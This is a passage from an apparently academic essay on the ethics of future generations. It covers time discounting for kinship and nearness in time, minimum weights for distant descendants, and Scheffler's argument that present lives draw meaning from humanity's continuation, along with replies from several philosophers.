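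So no single discount rate can apply to the future in general. The rate would depend on who is discounting whom, but economists apply one rate to everyone.

Mogensen thinks much of this changes when a decision is for the whole world to make, as with climate change or, he suggests, risks from artificial intelligence. All later people will descend from members of the world community, so it can apply one set of weights to each generation as a whole and has no unrelated group to leave out.

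Nobody alive is outside the world community, but the philosopher Alex Dietz pointed out to Mogensen that this is an accident. The comparison with living strangers therefore need not disappear too. If we discovered humans on other planets, they would be strangers, and we can ask how many of them we would let suffer a loss to spare one of us the same loss. The absence of such people can hardly entitle us to care less about our distant descendants. Mogensen therefore keeps the limit and suggests that a future person's weight should never fall below 1/500.

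All this depends on the world community having reasons of its own, and Mogensen leaves open whether it does. Parents' reasons can't simply pass to the group, because a group that includes a boy's mother and father is not one of his parents. It is also unclear whether individuals must do their part in whatever the group has most reason to do.

Even where kinship allows discounting, it may not require much. Mogensen thinks a parent may buy a child an expensive present, but could just as well buy a cheap one and donate to children in extreme poverty. A parent who cared no more about their own child than about anybody else's would be open to criticism, but weighting the child hundreds of times more heavily is allowed, not required. By the same reasoning, the present generation would have to give some priority to nearer descendants, but the weights it chose could decline much more slowly than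 the steepest permissible ones.

### Lloyd's defence of nearness in time

Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends giving people more weight simply because they are nearer in time, which Mogensen avoids. He imagines a woman who will spend the rest of her life in a military bunker. One missile there will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and another will destroy a town of 6,000 in seventy years. She can stop only one. Many people Lloyd has discussed the case with think she should save the 5,000. This answer fits the view he calls Robust Temporalism, which holds that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives, and that people sometimes *must* save the smaller, nearer group.

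Lloyd explains why time should matter by comparing it to friendship or shared nationality. At any moment, a person can influence some future events and no past ones. The woman in the bunker and the people of the first town can influence almost exactly the same events, including nearly everything that will happen over the next seventy years. Those events will all be in the past by the time the second missile is due, so she shares a set of responsibilities with the first town that she doesn't share with the second. Lloyd thinks this may be a tie strong enough to ground special duties. His view doesn't commit him to caring less about people who are far away in space, because the overlap in what they and the woman can influence is equal for any two people in danger at the same future moment, wherever they are.

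The proposal is ingenious, but it probably does not capture ordinary concern for descendants. Only moral agents have responsibilities to share, and Lloyd accepts that the argument gives no extra weight to nearby beings who lack moral agency. These beings seem to include babies, for whom people's concern is usually strongest.

Lloyd agrees with Parfit that the weights must level off. If they fell at a constant rate, one death today would matter more than a billion deaths far enough in the future. At 1% a year, that point is a little over 2,000 years away. Lloyd finds this extremely implausible. On his account it would be wrong because, although the special tie fades to nothing, there is also a general duty to save people, which doesn't depend on any tie.

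### How a minimum weight undoes moderation

Parfit, Mogensen and Lloyd all reject letting the weight of later generations shrink towards zero. But with any minimum weight above zero, the total grows without limit as the number of generations grows. With a minimum of 0.01, 10,000 generations count for at least as much as 100 generations at full weight. At thirty years each, 10,000 generations would take 300,000 years, roughly as long as our species has existed.

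In the middle rows of the table, every generation gets the minimum weight, plus an extra weight for family ties that shrinks by a fifth with each generation.

| Weights | Total for the next 10 generations | Next 100 | Next 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight for seven generations, then none | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| *w* = 0.8, no minimum | 3.6 | 4 | 4 |
| *w* = 0.8, minimum 1/500 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 24 |
| *w* = 0.8, minimum 1/100 | 3.6 | 5 | 104 |
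| Equal weight for all | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

The minimum weight makes almost no difference over ten generations, but over 10,000 it accounts for nearly all of the total, and the family ties that were supposed to explain people's concern hardly matter. Allowing for the chance that humanity ends early does not change this much. Greaves and her co-authors gave humanity a 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years. That chance adds about 33,000 generations in expectation, which at a minimum weight of 1/500 count as much as 67 generations at full weight.

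Mogensen accepts this result. He writes that concern for very large future populations could still dominate, and that the present generation may have to make very great sacrifices. Discounting for kinship therefore does not solve the problem that led Arrow to discount.

Lloyd is more hopeful. He considers a donor with $3,500, roughly the cost of saving one life through the Against Malaria Foundation. On the most optimistic estimate he cites, work to prevent extinction from engineered diseases costs ten cents per year of life, or $7 for a life of seventy years, so the same money would add 500 lives in expectation. Nearly all of those people would live in the very distant future. If the minimum weight is somewhat below 1/500, the donor should give to the malaria charity, and Lloyd finds it plausible that saving one person tomorrow is a stronger duty than saving 500 people in a million years.

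So Lloyd's argument works only if the minimum weight is below 1/500, and Mogensen thinks the weight should never fall that low. Both rely on intuition for their figures. The cost estimate matters at least as much as the minimum, because the range Lloyd cites runs from ten cents to $100 per year of life. At $100, the donation to prevent extinction would add only half a life in expectation, and donating to fight malaria would be better even without discounting. If preventing extinction cost a tenth of the optimistic estimate, Lloyd would need a minimum below 1/5,000.

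The difficulty seems to apply to any way of weighting generations. If there is no minimum weight, there is some date after which a billion deaths matter less than one death today, and if there is a minimum, a large enough future outweighs the present. A person can still be moderate by adding a separate limit on how much any generation has to give up, as Parfit suggested, but the moderation then comes from the limit rather than the weights.

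### Changes of plan

Weights that level off also have the awkward consequence that people's priorities change predictably over time. Suppose that people today give their own generation a weight of 1, their children's generation 0.5 and their grandchildren's generation 0.4. They can protect 100 people in the children's generation or 150 in the grandchildren's. The first option scores 50 and the second 60, so they put money aside for the grandchildren. Thirty years later the children are in charge and use the same weights. Protecting 100 people in their own generation now scores 100 and protecting 150 in the next scores 75, so they spend the money on themselves.

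This never happens with a constant *w*, because the ratio between neighbouring generations stays the same. That is one reason economists like constant rates, and the philosopher John Broome considers predictable reversals of policy incompatible with rational agency. Mogensen replies that attitudes can be inconsistent only if the same agent holds them. Two people who disagree are not being inconsistent, and neither are two generations with different loyalties.

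This works well for generations that never meet. It is less convincing over thirty years, because many of the people who set the money aside will still be alive and voting when others propose to spend it. Lloyd gives an example involving a single person. A man wants to set up a charitable foundation to support a museum of ancient Mesopotamia, for the sake of his wife, an archaeologist. A reliable oracle tells him that she will die in several decades and that he will then marry a cancer researcher. He now has some reason to write a charter that his later self cannot change, and doing so does not seem irrational, even though he knows that his later self will have good moral reasons for wanting to change it.

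Reversals therefore don't prove that declining weights are mistaken, but they do cause practical problems. Each generation has a reason to limit the next one's choices, and any protection that needs upkeep for centuries, such as a nuclear waste store, depends on people whose priorities will have changed. But nobody would be left to reconsider a decision that led to extinction.

### Weights for people who would never exist

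All these weights measure how much a harm or benefit to somebody counts. Mogensen asks what the present generation should give up to benefit those who follow, and Lloyd asks whom to save from death. In both cases the people concerned, or others in their place, will exist whatever happens. A catastrophe in 2035 that kills a girl born in 2030 fits this pattern, because she exists and her weight measures how much losing most of her life matters. But the catastrophe also prevents later generations from existing, and it is a further step to use *w* = 0.8 to count this as a loss of four generations.

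Lloyd grants longtermists, only for the sake of argument, that the duty to bring 500 people into existence is as strong as the duty to save 500. If it were a tenth as strong, the 500 future lives would count as 50, and a minimum weight just below 1/50 would be enough for the donor to choose malaria. If there were no such duty, the future lives would count for nothing, even with no discounting. Someone who agrees with Frick that reasons to benefit people depend on their existing could accept *w* = 0.99 and still see no loss if the future people never existed.

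The reasons for discounting do not all apply to extinction either. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, include "existential contingency" among the considerations that should make concern for future wellbeing fall over time. The philosopher Duncan Purves, whom Lloyd discusses, develops a similar idea. The further in the future people live, the more likely they are to owe their existence to a policy chosen today, and if their lives are worth living, they have some reason to be glad of that policy even if it also harmed them. That may be a reason to discount the damage done by a policy of depletion, but it does not apply to extinction, because nobody would be alive to be glad of the policy.

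People who want there to be later generations may not want each one less than the one before. A woman might long for grandchildren but not mind whether her line continues after 2300. Another might not want grandchildren, yet be as appalled by the thought of humanity ending in 2300 as in 2200. The second woman's concern does not depend on family ties, so it cannot be measured by a weight based on how those ties fade.

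## Whether present lives draw meaning from a continuing humanity

A woman who wants no grandchildren might still be appalled by the thought of humanity dying out, because of what it would do to her own life. If she writes history books or restores churches, she takes for granted that people will be around to read the books and use the churches. In *The Afterlife*, a pair of lectures, Scheffler (2012) argues that most people rely on the future in some such way, usually without noticing. The lectures became the core of *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), which also contains replies by the philosophers Susan Wolf, Harry Frankfurt, Seana Shiffrin and Niko Kolodny.

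By the "collective afterlife" Scheffler means that other people will go on living after one has died. He does not believe that anyone survives their own death. He thinks that if people were not confident that others would live on, many of the things they do would matter less to them, or not at all. If he is right, people have a stake in humanity's future that does not depend on family ties or on any view about merely possible people.

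### The doomsday and infertility cases

If a woman learned that she would live to a normal age but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after her death, Scheffler predicts that she would be dismayed and would lose interest in many of her plans. He thinks hardly anyone in her position would dismiss the news on the grounds that they wouldn't be alive to see it, or would react only after working out whether the end of all joy outweighs the end of all torture.

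Much of her dismay obviously comes from knowing that the asteroid would kill her children and friends, most of them well before their time. Scheffler thinks the prospect of their deaths would horrify her even if nobody else were threatened. She would also lose a common consolation, since people who expect friends to outlive and remember them can think of the future as "a party one had to leave early".

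To find out whether anything else is at work, Scheffler considers P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which all humans have become infertile. By 2021 nobody has given birth for more than twenty-five years. Everyone can live out a normal lifespan, but suicide has increased, people lavish attention on dolls and pets, and the British government has opened porn shops to maintain interest in sex.

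In the infertility case, nobody dies early, and Ana has no particular person to fear for, because the people who will never be born have no identities. Every nation, language and religion still ends, as Scheffler acknowledges, so some of Ana's dismay might be about that.

The infertility scenario adds a loss that the doomsday case lacks, since anyone who hoped to become a parent no longer can. Timmerman points out in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* that such people have often chosen their jobs, homes and partners with children in mind, and that teachers and paediatricians would suffer too. This could explain a good deal of misery without any concern for humanity as a whole. The clearest test would be the reaction of people over sixty who don't work with the young and never wanted grandchildren.

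Scheffler draws three conclusions from the two cases, and each needs its own test:

- Many activities would seem less worthwhile to people who knew that humanity was about to end.
- These people would often be right, because the worth of the activities really does depend on humanity continuing.
- In some important respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival.

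### Which activities would seem less worthwhile

How badly the news would affect an activity depends on what the activity needs from the future. The table gives Scheffler's expectations.

| Activity | What it needs from later people | What Scheffler expects |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer research | They are most of the patients, and may have to finish the work | Much less motivation |
| Keeping up a tradition | Somebody to inherit it | Much less motivation |
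| Art and scholarship | An audience, often an imagined one | Uncertain, but at risk |
| Having children | A world for the children to live in | Few would want children before doomsday |
| A good meal | Nothing obvious | Perhaps less enjoyment |
| Friendship | Nothing obvious | Still important, perhaps more so |
| Relief from severe pain | Nothing | No change |

Putting a hotel on a Monopoly board would also keep whatever importance it had, he adds, because it was already pointless.

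Cancer research is his clearest example, but he overstates it when he writes that even an immediate cure would bring benefits only for a very short time. That is true if Ana is eighty. If she is 35 and lives to 85, doomsday is fifty years away, and in the infertility case the last babies will reach the age when cancer is common in about sixty years. A cure within ten years would help an enormous number of people. She would still lose all the patients in later generations, and the hope that somebody else will succeed if she fails. The news would do more to undermine longer-term work, such as designing a store to keep nuclear waste away from people for ten thousand years. Altshuler notes in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife* that infertility could make some projects more urgent, such as protecting the African rhino from humans, which would become a task with an end in sight.

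Scheffler finds it surprising that people cheerfully work towards goals that nobody will reach until after they are dead. Their own absence from the result evidently doesn't bother them, but everyone else's would. This is his reply to the objection that it is trivial that people give up on goals they can no longer reach.

Art is harder to judge. In his reply to Scheffler, Frankfurt says that painting a marvellous picture could satisfy the painter enormously even if nobody would be alive to admire it more than thirty days after her death. He thinks the same holds for anything people value for its own sake. Altshuler answers that someone can still think philosophy valuable and yet see no point in producing more of it. He imagines Frankfurt alone with a quill and a scroll on an island that will sink soon after his death, and doubts that Frankfurt would bother to write his reply to Scheffler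 there. But as Altshuler recognizes, the example mainly shows that writers need readers. Ana would have readers for the rest of her life in both of Scheffler's cases, so Altshuler has to add that writers want lasting approval and want their work to belong to a continuing conversation. That is surely true of some writers, but many others would be content to be read in the present.

Scheffler's doubts about the good meal rest on a more speculative idea. People understand eating well, or reading a novel, as part of a good life, and he suggests that they understand a good life as having a place in a chain of generations. If the chain is about to end, they can't be sure what a good life would be, or whether one is still possible. The main support for this is James's novel, whose narrator finds that pleasure comes rarely and feels like pain. Novels are weak evidence, and there are other explanations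 within this one. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, points out that James's characters hoard goods because no younger generation will look after them in old age. Scheffler answers the general worry about old age by imagining that robots could provide the care. He finds it incredible that people would then contemplate the end of humanity as calmly as they contemplate their own deaths.

Scheffler also considers whether the shock comes only from disappointed expectations. People in the infertility case grew up expecting humanity to continue, whereas everyone grows up knowing that they will die. He thinks that children raised as the last generation would be no better off, because they would lack confidence in the value of their activities from the start. He may be right, but he gives no evidence for this, and children are good at finding activities that interest them.

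Wolf expects people to recover. According to the summary of her reply in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Death and the Afterlife*, she agrees that the news would be unsettling at first but sees no good reason why people should not eventually "snap out of it". A footnote in Scheffler's lectures gives her some indirect support by describing the philosopher Dan Moller's argument, which draws on findings that people are surprisingly resilient after losing a spouse or partner. Scheffler replies that Moller is concerned with losses that have happened, while he is concerned with losses that people foresee. It probably helps Scheffler more that bereaved people recover in a world that still has a future. But if people cope better than expected with so severe a loss, there is some reason to doubt forecasts of permanent despair.

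The debate has so far relied on forecasts of this kind. Hiller calls the value people place on later generations an empirical question, but neither he nor Scheffler nor any other critic cited here reports an experiment that presented people with the doomsday or infertility case. Hiller mentions only loosely related research. Economists and psychologists find that people heavily discount benefits to future generations, while researchers studying what the psychologist Erik Erikson called generativity find that many people, especially later in life, grow more concerned for those who will come after them. Neither finding shows whether Ana would stop enjoying her work. Scheffler says only that he is describing his own attitudes and those of anyone who shares them, and he has in mind people who do not believe in a personal life after death.

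### Whether the activities would really lose their worth

Even if Ana did lose heart, she might be making a mistake. Scheffler addresses this question with another thought experiment, in which Ana no longer cares about her work because humanity is dying out, and an all-powerful being offers to help. It can restore human fertility and tell her so, or it can give her a drug that makes her falsely believe it has. Either would revive her enthusiasm. If she thinks the drug is a worse way of making her work matter, she must already believe that the work's worth depends on later people actually existing, not just on her expecting them to.

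The experiment shows what Ana believes, and Scheffler concedes that her belief could be false. He finds it implausible that such a belief is false about cancer research or efforts to keep a community alive, but he is less certain about intellectual work. A historian who loses faith in his planned study of Bulgarian military history may be making a mistake, or he may have discovered how much the value of such work always depended on its place in a continuing history.

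Timmerman offers a case in which it is hard to see any loss of worth. Alice is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph it, and the guests will not discuss it with anyone else. Halfway through, she learns that no more children will be born. The same people will still see the sculpture and enjoy it as much as she had expected. Scheffler could say that she is no longer helping to hand on the tradition of sculpture, but a work that nobody else will hear about would have contributed little to the tradition anyway.

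Wolf's main point is also about how people ought to react. Even if people knew humanity was ending, she writes, they could "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other". None of these requires later generations, although some ways of doing them do. Timmerman adds that most people's projects are aimed mainly at those already alive, and that people could replace the rest with others just as meaningful. He compares people facing the end of humanity to a family who spend years preparing to visit the Louvre, which burns down the night before their visit. The family are right to be upset, but they then have a better holiday than the one they planned.

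It seems that if humanity had no future, an activity would lose worth roughly in proportion to how much of its purpose depends on people not yet born. That share is large for cancer research and almost zero for making an ice sculpture. This supports Scheffler's claim about many activities, but not his broader remark that humanity must have a future if the very idea of things mattering is to "retain a secure place".

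### Johnston's Ponzi scheme

The philosopher Mark Johnston, reviewing the book in Boston Review, argues that if the sweeping version were true, nothing would ever have mattered. He doubts that the mere existence of later people could be enough to sustain meaning in the present. A future in which humans were livestock for hungry aliens would demoralise him at least as much as no future at all. So the condition would have to be that later people live worthwhile lives, and this leads to trouble:

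1. People can live worthwhile lives only if some later people do.
2. Humanity will end one day, so there will be a last generation.
3. Nobody comes after the last generation, so its members do not live worthwhile lives.
4. The generation before it therefore has no worthwhile lives after it either, and so its members do not live worthwhile lives.
5. The same reasoning applies to every earlier generation, back to the first.

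Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays existing investors with money from new ones and collapses when no more join. He rejects the condition because human lives plainly have been worthwhile. He thinks that eating, conversation, music, lovemaking and raising children bring a joy that needs no later confirmation, and that even the last people could be thankful for all the good that human lives have contained.

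The argument is valid, but the collapse occurs only if worth depends *entirely* on the future. Suppose instead that a share *s* of what makes a generation's lives worthwhile stands on its own, and that the rest depends on how worthwhile the next generation's lives are. On a scale where 1 is a fully worthwhile life, the last generation scores *s*. The one before it scores *s* + (1 − *s*)*s*, and a generation with *k* more to come scores

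1 − (1 − *s*)^(*k* + 1).

| Share that stands on its own | Last generation | 1 more to come | 10 more to come | 30 more to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A tenth | 10% | 19% | 69% | 96% |
| Half | 50% | 75% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The top row is Johnston's Ponzi scheme. In the other rows, the loss is large for people near the end but almost nothing for people long before it. Scheffler accepts that friendship and relief from pain would keep much of their importance, so his considered view belongs in one of the lower rows. The figures for *s* are only illustrations, since nobody has measured it. A single value is also unlikely to fit activities as different as cancer research and eating lunch.

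### How long is long enough

People who know some astronomy know that humanity will end one day, and hardly any of them mind. Scheffler and Johnston both discuss Alvy Singer in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, who at nine refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. The scene is funny because the end is billions of years away. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if the end were due shortly after his own death, but Wolf thinks he should do his homework either way.

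Scheffler answers that people need humanity to survive for "a healthy and indefinitely long period" after their deaths, but do not need it to last forever. He is not sure they have a reason for this distinction. He guesses that they simply don't know how to fit billions of years into judgments they normally make on the scale of a human life.

The table suggests a reason. If each generation's lives depend partly on the next, the effect on present lives of an end thirty generations away, or about nine hundred years, is weakened thirty times. Particular activities also have limits of their own, and hardly any needs humanity to last a million years. A cure for cancer needs patients for long enough to justify the effort, and a novelist might be delighted with two centuries of readers.

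This makes Scheffler's argument a poor basis for the longtermist view, in which nearly everything at stake lies in the very distant future. If half of what makes lives worthwhile doesn't depend on humanity's survival, humanity's end in 2300 would deprive people now alive of about 0.1% of that worth. If only a tenth is independent, they would lose about a third, but almost all the benefit of survival would still come from the first thousand years. Johnston similarly argues that someone who wanted humanity to continue only to preserve her own sense of purpose could accept horrible global warming, provided it came more than a few generations after her death.

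Like the seven-generation limit, this horizon moves forward with time, and people alive in 2270 would need a future as much as anyone does now. But Ana can count their need as a reason to act today only if she cares about them and not just about what their existence does for her.

### Whether future strangers matter more than one's own survival

Scheffler observes that everyone now alive will be dead before very long, yet world leaders don't treat this as a crisis and most people get on with their lives. He thinks people would regard it as a catastrophe if nobody new were going to be born, even though no living person would die any sooner. He concludes that, in these respects, people care more about whether future strangers are born than about whether they themselves, or anyone they love, will survive. Srinivasan, in *After the Meteor Strike*, asks how concern for humankind as a whole could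 possibly outweigh self-love and tribal loyalty.

Hiller thinks the argument is fallacious. In the infertility case, living people die at the usual age and nobody replaces them, and the combination may be catastrophic even if neither part is on its own. He compares it to crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. A traveller who lost the apples could survive on the oranges. Losing the oranges as well would be fatal, but this does not make oranges more valuable than apples, because the traveller could have lost the oranges first.

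Hiller gives made-up values to the situations that Scheffler compares. They leave a gap:

| | Later generations exist | No later generations |
|---|---|---|
| Living people go on living indefinitely | 11,000 | ? |
| Living people die at the usual age | 10,000 | 100 |

Human mortality reduces value by 1,000 here, the difference between the two figures on the left. Infertility reduces it by 9,900, the difference between the two at the bottom. These differences make later generations seem almost ten times as important as living people's survival, but the comparison also depends on the missing figure. If that figure is also 10,000, the two are equally valuable, and either can largely make up for the loss of the other. If it is 10,500, living people's survival matters more. Hiller suspects that most people would choose indefinite life for those now living over an indefinite succession of later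 generations. He acknowledges that this is another armchair guess, but his criticism of the argument does not depend on it.

Altshuler has a different explanation for people's calm about death. They chose their careers, friendships and hobbies knowing that they would die, so that knowledge does not ruin these pursuits. A fair comparison would need immortal beings who discovered that they were mortal. Their projects, which might include sailing around the universe or watching every star go out, would presumably collapse. Scheffler compares deaths that come at the expected time with an extinction that comes far too early. The contrast shrinks if death also comes early, because someone who learns at thirty that she has six months to live will abandon many of her plans too, and people are calm about both death and extinction when both are far off. Johnston adds that people care about their friends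 as mortals, whose end they already expect, but do not think of the species that way.

Johnston also objects that something can be necessary for other things to matter without mattering more than they do. Nothing would matter to anyone without the Big Bang, yet nobody cares more about the Big Bang than about their children. Scheffler had considered a similar objection about oxygen, and answered that humanity's survival, unlike oxygen, also matters to people in its own right, and that they would see humanity's end as a *reason* for other things to matter less. This explains well how humanity differs from oxygen, but it doesn't establish how much humanity matters compared with a person's own life.

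Scheffler claims that people's ability to go on finding things worthwhile depends more on confidence in humanity's survival than on confidence in their own. This claim is narrower than his most quotable sentences suggest, and he denies that people care more in general about humanity's survival than about their own. Altshuler's point about adaptation explains why this dependence might exist without making Scheffler's claim false. But it also makes the dependence weak evidence about whether people would choose humanity's survival over their own.

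A direct choice would be better evidence. Scheffler imagines choosing between dying sooner while humanity survives and living longer as the only human on Earth. He would choose the earlier death without hesitation, but mostly, he says, because a life entirely alone would hold almost nothing of value. Kolodny suggested a variant in which the second option is a long life among other people, with humanity ending when one dies, so fear of solitude cannot explain choosing the earlier death. According to *Kolodny, Niko* (2014), a set of anonymous notes on his reply, Kolodny thinks people would sincerely see themselves as having stronger reasons to choose humanity's survival.

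Many people probably would, but it is hard to say why. In Kolodny's variant, humanity's end would kill Ana's children and friends, so love for them could be reason enough. Johnston notes that numbers also complicate the case, because even slight goodwill towards each stranger adds up across billions. He tries to correct for this by imagining that half of humanity is one's own tribe, which has become infertile. If the tribe dies now, the others will repopulate the world and humanity will last about seven more generations. If the tribe lives, humanity will end a few generations after its last members die. Johnston does not know what he would choose, and he suspects that any answer he gave would flatter him.

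### For whose sake people want humanity to continue

Wolf and Frankfurt also object to Scheffler's conclusion that his cases reveal the limits of human egoism. If Ana needs later generations in order to enjoy her own life, she has a self-regarding reason to want them. Frankfurt adds that natural selection may simply have given people a desire for their species to continue. The notes on Kolodny's reply include a similar suggestion, that the concern may be ultimately egoistic. Scheffler answered that the word "egoism" matters little, since people would still be surprisingly vulnerable to the fate of strangers. That is a fair point about vulnerability, but Ana's motive affects how far her concern extends, because concern for later people themselves can reach beyond the generations she needs for her own enjoyment.

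In *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, Metz (2016) proposes a less self-centred account of the dependence. He reads Scheffler as saying that lives get meaning from *contributing* to humanity's later well-being. Many critics reply that contributing to one's own good or that of living people would be enough. Metz thinks that much of the meaning in people's lives comes instead from being *attached* to humanity's flourishing. A retired bus driver who expects to have no effect on the twenty-second century can still be attached to humanity in this way, as an emigrant can care about a home village she will never see again. If a reservoir is about to flood the village, she loses something even though she was doing nothing for it.

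Attachment is also a better fit than contribution for the reactions that Scheffler predicts. Grief can stop someone enjoying a good meal without making the meal any worse, and it can pass, as Wolf expects. But on this account, people's lives gain meaning from humanity's future because they already care about it, so the account does not by itself give someone who feels no attachment a reason to care.

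Concern for humanity need not come from a search for meaning. Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, imagines people who lack the outlook that Scheffler finds in our reactions. They think only experiences have value, judge everything by its consequences, have no special wish to preserve what they value, and do not care whether the future has a place for them or their values. These people could still dread extinction, because the last generation might suffer terribly and because a longer human history might contain more good. So dismay at the infertility case does not show that Ana shares Scheffler's outlook. Cholbi allows that Scheffler may have meant such dismay only as evidence of the outlook, but it is not very strong evidence if people with the opposite outlook would react the same way.

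Timmerman describes a case that helps separate the two sources of concern. Astronomers have overwhelming evidence that intelligent beings, with lives as good as ours, will appear on a distant planet in 2030 and thrive for hundreds of millions of years. Then they discover that a black hole will destroy the planet before the beings appear. Timmerman thinks people should regret this, because the universe will contain far less good than they had reason to expect. But it is hard to believe that Ana would lose interest in her work. If the end of human births would make her lose interest, her connection with humanity must explain why, since the amount of good lost could be the same in both cases.

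## Reasons to want humanity itself to continue

Several philosophers think people have reasons to want humanity to continue, such as their connection with it, its own value, or what the living owe the dead. None of these reasons is based on adding up future lives. Scheffler's *Why Worry About Future Generations?* presents four reasons of this kind.

Scheffler writes about future generations rather than future people in general. *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?* (Crocker, 2021) quotes his explanation that future people do not appear to us as "an unstructured group". We think of them as a succession in which each generation produces the next, as earlier ones produced us, and Scheffler wants that succession to continue.

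### Love, interest, valuation and reciprocity

Scheffler thinks that many people love humanity, in the sense that its destruction would distress them much as harm to a loved person would. He quotes with approval the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who in 1978 admitted to a "strong, personal, unprincipled preference" for human life continuing. Bennett thought it would be a great shame if "this great biological and spiritual adventure" came to an end. His preference did not rest on the happiness of possible people, which he denied was a reason to create them.

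Scheffler had already drawn reasons of interest from the doomsday and infertility cases: many activities are worth more to people if others will be around later. In his 2018 book he stresses that these cannot be people's only reasons. Meijers and Wolters (2020), in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, explain that he thinks people would hardly devote their careers to results they will never see if they did not already care what happens after their deaths. Meijers and Wolters conclude that love is arguably the foundation of the other three reasons.

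Reasons of valuation come from everything else that would disappear with humanity, such as beautiful singing, close friendships and hilarious jokes. Scheffler holds that nobody can value something without caring whether it lasts. This is truer of some things than others. Someone who values the Norwegian language will mind if nobody speaks it in 2300. But he can value last night's dinner with friends without wishing it had lasted for ever, although he probably wants people to keep having dinners like it.

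Reciprocity is the weakest of the four reasons. Scheffler argues that earlier and later generations depend on each other, because the living need later generations for their own activities to keep their value. This contradicts the usual assumption that later generations can do nothing for earlier ones. Corvino (2022), in *Why we need future generations*, accepts Scheffler's point but thinks it too weak to support extensive duties, since people also take part in long projects because they are paid to.

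Corvino offers an economic version instead. Companies spent about $2.9 trillion on research and development in 2019, partly in the hope of selling things to people who had not been born. Investors who bought Amazon shares at $18 in 1997 were also betting on future shoppers. If nobody expected any more births, much of this investment would stop and many people would lose their jobs. The unborn therefore already benefit the living, who have an interest in making sure that future people exist and are reasonably well off. But this benefit depends on what investors expect, so a generation that kept them confident while quietly ruining the world of 2300 would benefit just as much. Corvino argues that overlapping generations link the living even to people that remote, because each generation needs successors of its own, but any generation in that chain could cheat in the same way.

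### A disposition to preserve what people value

Scheffler thinks all four reasons rest on a conservative disposition, by which he means a wish to preserve what one values rather than a political outlook. He distinguishes valuing something from merely believing that it is valuable. A woman may believe that the world contains thousands of fine antique rugs, but value the one that has been in her family for generations. Damage to it would upset her, and she sees reasons to look after it that she does not see for other rugs.

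To value something in this sense, a person must be acquainted with it. Nobody can be attached to friends they have not made or novels no one has written. Concern for the future therefore has to begin with things that exist now or existed in the past, and people want humanity to continue because they are attached to what it already is and does.

Scheffler denies that this is an irrational preference for the status quo. He argues that nobody can be equally attached to present and future things, so nobody is irrational for failing to be. That is a good defence of having attachments, but it doesn't settle how much they should count in deciding who will exist. He allows that other reasons can outweigh them.

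Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, raises a different objection, that if what matters is preserving the things people now value, each generation might as well want culture to stand still indefinitely. Knutzen prefers another of Bennett's ideas, that extinction would be a shame because humanity has important business to finish. The main example is science, which aims at a systematic understanding of nature and can make progress towards it. Art may have no such goal. Picasso reportedly said "We have learned nothing in twelve thousand years" after visiting the cave paintings at Lascaux.

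Knutzen compares science to a relay race that lasts for many lifetimes, which the whole team wins although most of the runners are dead by the end. Science can be valuable without making anyone happier. Many people would like humanity to find out how common intelligent life is in the universe, even if the answer had no effect on anybody's welfare. Knutzen worries that this makes scientific progress resemble a huge chain of lights whose lovely pattern can be seen only from space, where nobody is looking. The comparison seems unfair to science, since the people who complete a theory also understand it. A more serious limitation is that a project like science can be finished. If physics were complete in the year 4000, that project would give humanity no reason to continue after that.

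### Value in humanity itself

Bennett called his preference unprincipled, but some philosophers think there is a principle behind it. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something of greater value could replace it. Suppose a museum can add a work worth 5 units of value without losing anything, or add one worth 10 by destroying another worth 5. A utilitarian is indifferent, because the total rises by 5 either way. Cohen thinks the museum has a reason not to destroy the work it has, because it should value that particular work and not just the amount of value in it. He distinguishes this from personal value, which a thing such as a family rug has for someone because of its special relation to them.

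Cohen's principle would give people a reason to refuse an offer to painlessly replace humanity with a slightly happier species. But Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that consequentialists can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as a source of value. No replacement would have humanity's 300,000 years of history, so the exchange might lower total value. The two explanations give different verdicts only when the new species is better off by enough to make up for the lost history, and many people's intuitions about such cases are probably unsteady.

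Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2017) argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable as an end and not only for what it leads to. The appropriate response to such value is to sustain what has it. A conservationist who values the blue whale wants the species to survive, which takes a healthy population, but does not want there to be as many whales as possible. Similarly, someone can want humanity to survive without wanting as many people as possible.

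This lets Frick condemn extinction while denying, as he does elsewhere, that people have reason to create others just because those others would be happy. He must also answer Broome's objection to the idea that adding happy people is neutral. Suppose a policy adds ten million happy people and makes everyone already alive slightly worse off. If adding people makes the world neither better nor worse, nor exactly equally good, then the whole policy may also be neither better nor worse. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out a real harm. Appealing to final value does not by itself answer Broome, because his example has nothing to do with whether humanity survives.

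It is also unclear what has the final value. Frick imagines people existing in separate generations, each starting from scratch and unaware of any earlier one. He writes that the species would survive but that much of what we mean by humanity would not. Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, takes this as a sign that he too thinks of humanity as something like a corporate body. Knutzen's relay race suggests a more modest reading of this idea, which may otherwise sound mysterious. A runner can want her team to win without believing that the team has moral standing beyond that of its members.

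### What the living owe the dead

Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman, described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. Literary Hub's *The Repugnance of Human Extinction* develops a similar idea, in which each generation is a trustee that receives cultural and natural assets on the understanding that it will pass them on, suitably modified. Ord (2020) dedicates *The Precipice* partly to the "hundred billion people before us, who fashioned our civilisation". He thinks the living may owe it to the roughly 10,000 generations before them not to break the chain.

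A trustee, however, holds assets for somebody. If no one else will be born, it is unclear whom the last generation would cheat by using everything up.

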